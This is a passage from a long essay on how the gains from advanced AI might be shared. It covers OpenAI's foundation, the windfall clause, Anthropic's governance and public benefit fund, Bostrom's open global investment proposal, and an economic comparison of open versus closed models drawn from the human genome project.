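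The attorneys general obtained conditions in return for not opposing the change. The foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A foundation committee can stop the release of a model. The foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance. These terms cover safety and control in much more detail than who should receive the foundation's money.

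The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried, whom Gioino interviewed, doubts that the foundation will restrain the company much. Nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board, so they would mostly be overseeing themselves. He does not expect anything drastic soon, but thinks OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if they get in the way of selling shares to the public. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, OpenAI is expected to pursue a listing as early as 2027.

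Still, the attorneys general are the only outsiders who have made OpenAI change its plans for the non-profit. They had the power to do this because OpenAI began as a charity. But each official answers only to people in one American state, while the charity's purpose is to benefit humanity.

Musk sued to enforce the original promise in 2024. He had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars in its early years, but by the time he sued he owned a competitor. He argued that Altman and his colleagues had turned a charity into a business for private gain. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, after former directors testified that Altman had misled them. The verdict does not establish that OpenAI kept its promises, since a claimant can lose for many reasons. But it left the restructuring in place, and it suggests that a donor who also owns a competitor is poorly placed to protect the public's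 share of the gains.

### A pledge that rises with profits

OpenAI wrote its profit cap into its corporate structure and could later renegotiate it with the people whose profits it limited. A windfall clause, the pledge that Bostrom suggested in 2014, is closer to a contract with people outside the company. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a version that covers only profits so large that a transformative breakthrough must explain them. Companies would sign it before any of them had a serious prospect of earning that much.

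The pledge works like an income tax, with rates that depend on the company's profit as a share of world economic output. In the paper's example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Profit in that slice | Rate | Gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $268 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
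| 1% to 10% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | None | 50% | Nothing |

The company gives away $488.12 billion, a little under a tenth of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit within its slice, so the company always keeps at least half of any extra dollar it earns and still has a reason to earn more.

No AI company is close to owing anything. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, so a company would start to pay only when its annual profit passed $118 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. A company that made a $3 trillion profit in today's economy would owe about $375 billion, or $47 for each person alive, compared with the $250 per person paid by the hypothetical company near the beginning, which gave away everything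 above $1 trillion.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company's directors might agree to this, and that the law would probably let them, because the payments are so unlikely. They estimate that if a company in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching the example's profits by 2060, and would then pay $488 billion a year forever, the expected cost would be about $650 million in present value. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. American courts generally let directors make donations that could plausibly help the company, and they judge a decision by what the directors knew at the time. For example, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg share options in 2005 that later brought him more than $5 billion, but the grant would not have looked excessive given what the company was worth in 2005.

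This reasoning was stronger in 2019 than it is now. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of starting the same payments in ten years, their expected cost is roughly $190 billion at the paper's 10% discount rate. Directors could hardly describe that as ordinary corporate giving. Bostrom advised making such bargains early, and by this arithmetic the expected cost rises quickly for companies that wait.

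Taxes could serve the same purpose, with an elected government in charge. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall, and would reduce a company's pledge if taxes and gifts together became too heavy. The clause's advantages over a tax are that it needs the agreement of individual companies instead of a political majority, and that the money can cross borders. O'Keefe and colleagues would spend part of it on people who lose their jobs to automation, for instance on retraining or a kind of insurance against becoming unemployable.

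*Democratising AI* (2023) gives a reason to distribute the gains much more widely: AI models owe their abilities to centuries of human writing and other work. On that view, the money is partly payment for work people have already done, so someone who keeps their job has as good a claim to it as someone who loses theirs.

The paper warns that companies might also avoid paying, through clever accounting or by simply refusing. A company could also owe little without any dishonesty, because it won't make much profit if it spends its revenue on more computing power. Anthropic has already committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. A company could be extremely powerful for years before a pledge based on profit produced any money.

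### Who runs Anthropic

Several OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, so they could take OpenAI's structure into account when designing their own. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated purpose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

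The duty to balance these interests mainly protects directors who want to put something ahead of profit. It does not require the company to give anybody money. Under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over it, so somebody who loses a job to Anthropic's models has no claim. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) points out that the company also warned investors it "cannot assure" them that it will achieve its purpose.

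Anthropic's more unusual feature is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects four of the seven directors, but it can dismiss the chief executive only through the board (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their colleagues and successors (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). One of the five trustee seats was empty when the company issued its final prospectus.

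The seven founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors. Any four founders can decide how to cast that vote. Ordinary shareholders have the remaining 49.9%, so even together they cannot outvote the founders. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, and neither has a general vote. Zinner notes that big suppliers instead have contractual rights, such as deciding when Anthropic may draw on promised financing, but there is no evidence that any has used them to pressure the company.

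Anthropic therefore has several groups with binding powers, but control is still exclusive as defined at the start, because every decision stays inside one company. The founders and the trustees are independent of the shareholders. No foreign government, customer or workers' organisation has a vote.

Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter doubt that guardians like the trust can force a company to keep its word against its own interests. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted a board of independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company selling Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts followed, and seven American states withdrew pension money from Unilever. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights to the brand,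 against the directors' wishes, and later got rid of its ice cream business.

Fried wrote before Anthropic's listing that he preferred its structure to OpenAI's because a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. He expected trustees who knew this to use their power moderately. The prospectus gives insiders the power to overrule the trust. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets it as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees vote with a special class of shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

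This protects the mission from impatient investors fairly well. It protects it much less if the founders change their minds, and they could probably bring most employees with them, as Altman did in 2023. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell what the trust is entitled to do about it. Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the trust's governing documents have not been published.

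The founders' special share will lapse after most of them have left. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board. The trust would matter most at that point, unless AI had already transformed the economy.

### Anthropic's 5%

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced a fund to give away part of its stock. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares and lets the board add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50%. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay money directly to groups such as workers whom AI has displaced. It cannot use the shares for lobbying or political donations.

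The commitment needed shareholders' approval. They presumably gave it, because Anthropic has since issued 846,840,960 shares to the fund, slightly less than 5% of the total counting all options and similar rights. Anthropic then went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November at an offer price of $83 a share, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

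Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, so 5% would be worth about $48 billion, or $6 for each person alive. At the offer price, the fund's shares are worth $70 billion, or nearly $9 per person. The fund could pay this out only once, while the windfall clause would pay every year. But the shares already exist, and Anthropic would currently owe nothing under the windfall clause.

Like the windfall clause, the extra 2% steps let the public's share grow with the company's success. They start from the offer price, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026), a Japanese news report. If each 50% rise builds on the one before, the share price has to reach $124.50 for the first step and about $630 for the fifth, when the fund could own 15%. The board may add up to 2% at each step but does not have to add any, so the fund could also still own 5%. A fixed rule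 would have cost Anthropic no more in the cases where it intends to contribute.

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to public purposes, most of them outside the fund, which gets 5%. The founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, or about 8% of the company. The remaining 7% or so must come from employees' donations and the shares Anthropic adds to match them. Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that about half the employees take part.

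The founders' pledges are worth about $120 billion at the offer price, much more than the fund, but Mint reports that they are not binding. Keeping them would be admirable philanthropy, but the founders could give away most of their fortunes and still control the company. Each can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the time of the listing before losing a vote in the special share.

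### Who can hold them to it

| Promise | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's shares | The attorneys general of Delaware and California | The foundation's board, within charity law and the agreed conditions | The foundation's board |
| Windfall clause | Whoever the contract gives the right to sue | The parties to the contract | A distributor that the contract names |
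| Anthropic's fund | Perhaps shareholders, but none of the intended recipients | Anthropic, unless it adopts rules that tie its hands | Anthropic, unless it appoints somebody else |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Nobody | Each founder | Each founder |

None of these arrangements lets the recipients choose. A poor country or a redundant worker can ask for money and hope.

The weak point of Anthropic's fund is its legal form. The fund is an ordinary limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which says a charity would have allowed fewer kinds of giving. The company form has a real advantage, since American charities cannot easily pay cash to people who are not in need. But a charity's money has to stay in charity, while a company can normally reorganise or close its own subsidiary. Until the fund sells or hands over shares, nobody outside Anthropic has received anything. When Anthropic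 announced the fund, it promised to publish more about the fund's governance in the coming months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. An independent board and a rule against taking shares back would remove most of the doubt about whether the shares will benefit outsiders.

Some early criticism got facts about the fund wrong. David Sacks wrote that Anthropic had put 20% of its equity into the fund's company, when the figure is 5%, though he was right that its public value "remains to be seen". The investor Vijar Kohli complained in Asianet Newsable's *Musk Wants AI Firm To Hand Shares Directly To Public* that whoever ran the fund would gain influence over Anthropic, but the fund's shares carry no vote.

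Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public and said he would do so himself, but did not explain how. The company would at least no longer choose the recipients. Each person alive would get about a tenth of an Anthropic share, and the cost of delivering it to people without bank accounts might consume much of its value. A government could instead hold shares for its citizens, or people abroad could buy their own, but neither depends on a company's generosity.

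OpenAI's foundation is easier to hold to its promises than Anthropic's trust because two attorneys general have the legal power to enforce them. Anthropic's trustees are more independent, since they are separate from the company's board, while most of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board. The best arrangement would be a charity that the attorneys general supervise and whose directors have no other role at the company.

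### No sole winner

In a November 2026 statement on superintelligence, OpenAI said it believes in "a competitive AI ecosystem in which many companies can succeed". It rejected a race that only one company wins, and said developers should keep competing, commercially and nationally, while agreeing on common standards.

The statement sets out the limits on AI's intelligence that Altman and Brockman wanted, with safeguards in place before each new threshold of capability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and has published its own results over time. The test at the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, even though this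 hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

This differs from the 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI offered to stop competing with a responsible rival that was close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI now wants every laboratory to keep competing under the same rules. The new position better suits a field with several strong laboratories, and it depends less on OpenAI's opinion of its rivals. But it requires an agreement that does not yet exist, while OpenAI could have kept the Charter's promise alone.

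The statement makes no commitment about profits. Competition would spread some of the gains by lowering prices, which may well be worth more to most people than a gift of $9. But competition would also shrink any gifts that depend on extreme profits. Under the windfall clause, one company that made $3 trillion today would owe about $375 billion. Three companies that made $1 trillion each would together owe less than $27 billion, because none would reach the 20% rate. A clause for a field with several winners should therefore apply to the industry's combined profits.

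Altman gave the same expectation, that there would be many successful AGI companies, as his reason for dropping the cap. If he is wrong and OpenAI becomes the only successful one, its other shareholders will keep most of what would have gone to the non-profit under the cap.

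## Open global investment: letting the whole world buy shares

If shareholders are going to keep most of the profits from AGI, one way to spread those profits widely is to let everybody become a shareholder. Bostrom proposed this in July 2025 and called it "open global investment". One or more companies would build AGI, and anybody in the world, including governments that the host country regards as rivals, could buy shares in them. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate the companies and promise not to seize them.

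Bostrom calls the plan basically the status quo, and he wrote it up mainly so that people could compare it with a Manhattan Project or a CERN for AI. He isn't strongly convinced of it, and he thinks it may be most useful as a reason to resist nationalisation. He intends it only for the years before full superintelligence.

### How the company would work

In the version with a single company, which Bostrom calls AGI Corp, investors could buy three kinds of share. All would pay a portion of the profits, but a Class A share would carry one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone could buy Class A. The other classes might be open only to citizens of countries that agreed to rules for responsible AI, with some of Class C going to founders and other key parties. The US government could also offer Class C shares to countries that helped it restrict chip exports. There might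 be a limit, perhaps 20%, on any one country's stake.

The numbers are only illustrations, but they show how much a group's share of the votes can differ from its share of the profits. Suppose 90% of the shares are Class A, 9% are Class B and 1% are Class C. The Class C holders then receive 1% of the profits and cast about 85% of the votes.

Governments would help AGI Corp get well ahead, for example by subsidizing it, limiting its competitors' access to chips, and waiving antitrust law so that it could buy those competitors. In the version with several companies, governments would do none of this, and the industry would look much like it does today. Investors who worried that one company would eventually take the whole market could buy shares in all of them. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

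The host government could still block unsafe products, vet staff or halt the development of more advanced models. It would give up the right to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

### Protecting the shareholders

Bostrom thinks an AGI company would be a more tempting target for nationalisation than Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading their factories across important political districts. An AGI company would have few jobs to spread around, voters might blame it for mass unemployment, and its profits could be enormous.

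He therefore suggests several layers of protection. Political leaders could publicly pledge to respect the company's property, and later put the pledge into laws and treaties. The company could hold some of its intellectual property through foreign subsidiaries and build data centres in many countries, as oil and mining companies do when they distrust a government. If the US government then seized the company, it would not get all of these assets.

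Foreign governments might also hold keys to the American data centres. Each would regularly send a signed message, and the machines would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine governments and a minimum of four messages, at least six governments would have to withhold their messages to stop the machines. Like MacAskill's kill switches, this works only if the host cannot disconnect the mechanism first.

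He relies most on political protection. If senators, generals, pension funds and foreign ministers all own shares, a government that wants to confiscate the company has to confront many powerful shareholders.

### Property rights instead of treaties

Bostrom's first reason for preferring shares is that property law is old and well tested, while a treaty can be weak. In American courts, a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty, and some treaties have no domestic effect until Congress passes laws to implement them. By contrast, the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

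Besides Britain's treatment after the Manhattan Project, he gives the example of the Sioux. In 1868 the United States guaranteed them the Black Hills of South Dakota by treaty, but the army seized the land after prospectors found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal taking and awarded the Sioux about $100 million. They have never accepted the money, which has grown to around $2 billion, because they want the land back.

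The case is good evidence against trusting treaties, but it also shows a limit of property rights. The Sioux won compensation after a century but did not get the Black Hills back. A government that took over AGI Corp and paid the market price would probably satisfy the Fifth Amendment, but the shareholders would still lose their votes and all later profits, which are most of what the plan offers them.

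Shareholders from rival countries have the least reason to trust that their shares are safe. Bostrom acknowledges that American law has let the government freeze or seize foreigners' assets in security crises, though often with court review or compensation. A serious confrontation with China over AI would be such a crisis.

### A stake for rivals

Bostrom's second reason is that a country that owns part of the winner has less to lose by coming second. In the race model, this allows the leader to be more careful. He thinks it might reduce the urgency of China's own AI companies a little, though he does not expect China to abandon them. He thinks the effect might matter more if everybody could see that racing was extremely dangerous.

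Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was an early and discouraging test. Institutional investors from mainland China and Hong Kong could not buy shares in the initial offering, according to Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*. Some of the article's sources attributed this partly to American arms-trade rules. Banks had applied the same exclusion to SpaceX, whose shares those investors could buy once trading began. One Chinese technology founder's family office was trying to buy Anthropic shares through a trust in the British Virgin Islands.

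Rich individuals will probably find a way to buy shares. But that does little to reassure the Chinese government, the investor whose fear of losing the AI race matters most.

### What is wrong with the alternatives

The third reason is that companies can sell shares now, without waiting for a treaty. Governments could add one later if they managed to agree.

Bostrom points out that an American national project would exclude 95.8% of the world's people and about three-quarters of its economy from ownership. It would also need huge sums from Congress, and the companies' managers and investors would resist it. Under his plan, both the company and the government must approve a dangerous system before it goes ahead, while a national project needs only the government's approval. The company's veto is useful, but it is much weaker when there are several companies because, as he acknowledges, if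 one declines to build something harmful and profitable, another may build it.

Bostrom's main complaint about a CERN for AI is that it would struggle to keep secrets, particularly if its foreign staff had diplomatic protection. A joint laboratory also would not stop anyone else from building AGI unless governments banned competing projects. Bostrom suggests that governments willing to do that might accept a ban that favoured AGI Corp instead, though he admits they might not. China could well find it easier to close its laboratories for an intergovernmental project than for an American company.

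An Intelsat for AI is closer to what he wants, because its members would invest and earn a return. He would add private investors, who could pay much of the cost and whose presence might make the United States hesitate to seize the assets. Multinationals seek similar protection when they bring prominent local families into a project in a country with unreliable courts.

Tax is a good reason for other countries to prefer the Intelsat model. At the current federal rate of 21%, AGI Corp would owe the United States up to $630 billion on a profit of $3 trillion, before paying foreign shareholders. An international organisation could negotiate an exemption more easily.

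Selling shares worldwide would not guarantee the monopoly that MacAskill wants from a treaty. He also wrote for Forethought that an international project should keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Shares help prevent that only while the country's government still obeys the courts.

### Would shares spread the gains more equally?

Bostrom disputes the common assumption that a government project would be fairer than a company. He uses the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everybody has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The world's wealth has a Gini coefficient of about 0.89. Shares are more concentrated than wealth in general. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, own about 35% of the country's wealth but 54% of its publicly traded shares. He therefore estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide.

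For the national project, he generously assumes that all Americans have equal stakes and nobody else has any. With two groups and equal shares within each, the Gini is the richer group's share of the gains minus its share of the population. Americans are 4.2% of humanity and would have 100% of the gains, so the Gini would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96, making an American project more unequal than the stock market by this measure.

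The ranking could easily change. If the project split 5% of its gains equally among people in the rest of the world, Americans would keep 95%, and the formula would give a Gini of 0.95 − 0.042, or about 0.91. In a year with $3 trillion of profit, each American would receive about $8,500 instead of $8,900, and everyone else would get about $20.

| Who receives the gains | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
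| Americans only, equally | 0.96 |
| The citizens of the five governments in the example near the beginning | 0.94 |
| The world's shareholders, in proportion to what they own now | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Americans, with 5% going equally to everyone else | 0.91 |
| Americans, with 10% going equally to everyone else | 0.86 |

If AGI Corp also divided 5% of its profits equally among everyone alive, its Gini would fall from about 0.91 to 0.86, and it would be ahead again. The equity gifts that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised could have some of this effect. Small sharing rules therefore affect the ranking as much as the choice between shareholders and a nation does.

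The Gini also doesn't show who gains. An American with no savings would get $8,900 from the national project and nothing from AGI Corp, while a German with a good pension fund would do better from AGI Corp. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth. If they received half of a $3 trillion profit, they would get nearly $19,000 each on average, and people with no investments would get nothing directly. The reason to prefer the shares is therefore much weaker for someone who cares mostly about the gap between rich and poor than for someone who cares mostly about the gap between countries.

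Bostrom adds that taxes on AGI Corp and its shareholders would make his plan more equal than 0.90 to 0.92 suggests, though Americans would benefit most. Neither figure counts cheaper services, which might be worth more to most people than the profits.

He applies the comparison to influence as well as money, but it is much less convincing for influence. Voting power is proportional to share ownership only if every share carries the same vote, and his own example has three classes of shares with very different voting rights.

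### Influence for those who can pay

Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little say in AGI Corp, but argues that they would probably have even less under the realistic alternatives, such as an American national project or a privately held company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for people too poor to buy their own, and let those people decide democratically how to vote the shares.

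This is a reasonable answer to people who prefer a national project, but buying enough shares to matter would be expensive. At the price investors paid in November, 1% of Anthropic would cost $15 billion, more than the annual output of many of the poorest countries.

Fund managers would cast many of the votes in any case. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. Bostrom compares this to representative democracy, in which citizens also delegate their power. But unlike citizens, investors get more votes if they can afford more shares, and they seldom choose an index fund for its manager's views on AI.

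Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, objects that the plan rewards founders and early investors for making a catastrophe more likely (summarised in Algon, 2025, *Open Global Investment*). Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, because he did not want to encourage another AI laboratory. Investors have since valued it at 1,500 times as much. He also recalled that the manager of the investment vehicle would have cast small investors' votes for them in that early round.

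Bostrom answered that these people invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax them more, for instance by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes above $1 trillion. That threshold is too high to do much about Dai's complaint. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds more than 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and each holding was worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The plan would allow a lower threshold, as long as the rate stayed well below 100%.

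### If the host breaks its promise

Critics doubt that any host country could credibly promise to leave AGI Corp alone. China restricts foreign investment and closely controls its companies, and even the United States might change its mind once it saw what the company was worth. Algon reports two replies from Bostrom. The first is that weak property rights in a country make the plan less likely to happen there, but not less desirable. The second is that investors still buy American bonds in large quantities, so they evidently expect the United States to honour its financial commitments.

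The bond market is weak evidence on this point. A government that cheats its lenders pays more the next time it borrows, and it always needs to borrow again, but it might need to seize AGI only once. Bostrom also acknowledges an exception in the record on bonds. During the Depression, the United States cancelled its promises to pay in gold, and in 1935 the Supreme Court denied a bondholder compensation by five votes to four.

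A government can also hurt foreign investors by cutting off their access to the AI, even if it leaves their shares alone. When the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's best models in June 2026, investors kept their shares. A foreign government with 20% of AGI Corp could likewise go on collecting dividends while its hospitals and army lost the product. Bostrom foresees such restrictions and accepts that they would give rivals a reason to build their own AI. Under his plan, those rivals would get only a share of the income, which would do little to make up for a military disadvantage.

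### Pressure to go faster

Shareholders might also push a company to take risks. In the online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader cited tobacco and fossil fuels as industries in which the profit motive had led people to act against the public interest. Bostrom replied that officials and charity executives abuse their positions too, so critics need a reason to think that companies are worse. Governments could still prohibit harmful products. He also notes in the paper that AGI would affect more than shareholders' dividends, because they have to live in the world their company creates.

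The plan's best protection is also a more specific reason for concern. If influential people own so much of AGI Corp that no government dares to seize it, they will also lose money whenever a government slows it down. Share prices already behave this way. Shares in SpaceX, which also develops AI, fell to $123.60 on 5 November, below their offer price of $135, amid fears of an AI slowdown as Republicans lost the midterm elections, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

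Another reader pointed out that someone who invests in an AI laboratory and then campaigns for strict regulation is acting against his own financial interest. Open global investment would put millions of pension savers and several governments in that position. Bostrom agrees that people who want to stop AGI altogether should not choose his plan. But people who only want the option of a long pause should also hesitate to choose it.

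A company can protect its managers from this pressure by giving investors fewer votes, as Anthropic has done. That makes it easier for managers to be cautious, but it removes most of the influence Bostrom wants to offer people around the world.

### How far the stock market has got

Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded long before Bostrom wrote his paper. SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November. OpenAI is the only one of the largest American developers that is still private. It filed confidentially for a listing in June and has now postponed it to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

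Anthropic expected to sell small investors up to 20% of its public offering, compared with the usual 5% to 10%, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO*. But the offering raised $81.3 billion for a company worth $1.5 trillion, so small investors could get at most about 1% of Anthropic. A group of companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia was due to buy $26 billion of shares privately, more than all the small investors together could buy.

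Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO country-wise broker list across markets* lists 15 countries where individuals could apply for shares at the offer price, including the United States, Britain, Japan and nine members of the European Economic Area. It doesn't include India or any country in Africa or Latin America. People elsewhere could generally buy shares once trading began, if they had a suitable broker, but by the end of the first day the shares cost 17% more than the offer price.

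Anthropic and SpaceX have let much of the world share in their profits while leaving decisions to a few people. Anthropic's shares carry very little control because the founders can outvote everyone else. According to *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026), insiders' shares at SpaceX carry ten votes each, and only the holders of those shares can remove Musk as chief executive.

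OpenAI said in June that its own listing might take a while because some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). Bostrom had anticipated this reluctance. Listed companies have to disclose information that competitors can use and explain themselves to analysts. He imagines a chief executive telling Wall Street that the company gave up billions of dollars because its models had a 40% chance of being conscious.

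The plan also needs promises from the US government that companies cannot make themselves. Under existing law, a government committee can block foreign investors from taking a large stake in a sensitive American company, and the rules for defence contractors can limit their votes and their access to information. If officials come to treat AGI companies as defence contractors, foreigners may be able to buy less of them than they can today.

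## Open release: the human genome and open-weight AI models

People who cannot buy shares in an AI company can still benefit from its work if the company publishes it. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the trained parameters (weights), run the model and modify it, usually for free. Biologists faced a similar choice between publishing and selling when they sequenced the human genome, and an economist later measured the effect of that choice.

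### Two efforts to sequence the genome

The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded consortium, started in 1990 and planned to finish by 2005. In 1996 the heads of its largest laboratories agreed in Bermuda to post new sequences online within 24 hours. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter founded Celera, a company that intended to sequence the whole genome in three years and sell access to the results. According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, Celera planned to release data every three months. When the consortium objected, Venter replied that quarterly release was much closer to nightly release than to no release at all.

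Competition from Celera's exclusive project probably sped up the public work. The consortium moved its deadline up to 2003 and concentrated on a rough draft. Both sides published drafts in February 2001. Celera then stopped sequencing, while the consortium continued until April 2003.

In the meantime, Celera used contracts to restrict the genes that only it had sequenced. Academics could use the data for free in non-commercial research but could not pass it on. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on the data had to negotiate a licence. Customers paid even though they knew the consortium would publish the same genes by 2003.

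### What two years of exclusivity did

*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010), a working paper later published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (2013), tracked research and diagnostic testing on the 1,682 genes, out of 27,882 known, that Celera had restricted. Between 2001 and 2009, scientists published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others. If the Celera genes had matched the others, there would have been about 1,400 more papers and 40 more tests.

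That comparison is unfair to Celera. The consortium had sequenced some genes early because they were medically important, such as the gene for Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were probably less promising to begin with. Williams therefore adjusted for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, and then tried two other approaches.

One analysis followed the same genes before and after they became public. While Celera restricted a gene, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on it each year, a fall of roughly 45% compared with the average gene. The other analysis compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the consortium published in 2002 with the 635 that it published in 2003, which had looked equally promising beforehand. Scientists were soon publishing new papers at similar rates on both groups, but they still knew less about the second group years later. This is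 consistent with each extra year of exclusivity causing a permanent loss of one year's research.

Williams puts the overall loss at 20 to 30%. That range is a fair summary but not a precise measurement, because the individual estimates run from 12% fewer papers with the fullest adjustments to 45% in the before-and-after comparison.

In theory, licences should have prevented the loss, since Celera and a company with a promising test would both gain from a deal. But the company would have had to describe its idea to Celera, which was developing its own tests and could have copied it. Celera's terms also confused academics. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

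The study has limits as a guide to AI. Some researchers presumably worked on other genes instead, so the figures overstate the loss to science as a whole. Williams also treats Celera's existence as a given. If the hope of profit sped up the sequencing of the whole genome by two years, that gain could outweigh the later losses.

Exclusive rights do not always have this effect. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that, on average, gene patents had no important effect on later research and investment. One possible explanation is that a patent application publicly describes the invention, while Celera restricted the data themselves. Closed AI models are more like Celera's data, because customers receive answers and never see the weights. However, anyone can buy those answers for a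 few dollars without negotiating a licence, which avoids much of the trouble Celera's customers had.

The consortium was not opposed to profit either. *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of the consortium's data-sharing rules, quotes one of its leaders as saying that investigators who turned the free data into a drug or a test might well patent the result. Patients still had to pay for what companies made from the data.

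### What exclusive control does to prices

Suppose 100 customers each want one unit of an AI service. The keenest customer would pay nearly 100, the next a little less, and so on down to zero, so Q customers will buy if the price is P = 100 − Q. Running the service costs 20 per customer.

If many companies offer the same service, competition lowers the price to 20, and 80 customers buy. Together they would have been willing to pay 3,200 more than they do, a difference economists call the buyers' surplus.

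A monopolist chooses the most profitable price. Its profit is (P − 20) × Q, or (80 − Q) × Q, which is highest when Q is 40 and the price is 60. The company earns 1,600 and the buyers' surplus falls to 800. The other 800 disappears because 40 people who would have paid more than the service costs to run now go without it.

This leaves out the cost of training the model. If training costs 1,000, the monopolist still makes 600, but companies that sell at 20 recover none of it. A company that expects perfect competition will therefore not train the model, and buyers will get nothing. If training costs 2,000, even the monopolist won't train the model, although the service would be worth 1,200 more to its users than it costs to train and run. A government could pay for the training and publish the weights, much as taxpayers paid for the public genome. It could also buy a finished model from its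 developer and publish it, as Williams suggests somebody could have done with Celera's data.

An open model can lower the price of the best closed model without being as good. Suppose anyone can run an open model for 20, but every customer values it at 30 less than the closed one. The closed company then cannot charge more than 50 without losing its customers. If customers value the open model at only 10 less, the limit falls to 30.

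| Situation | Price of the best model | Customers | Buyers' surplus | Profit before training costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Closed model, with an open one worth 30 less | 50 | 50 | 1,250 | 1,500 |
| Closed model, with an open one worth 10 less | 30 | 70 | 2,450 | 700 |
| The best model is open | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 |

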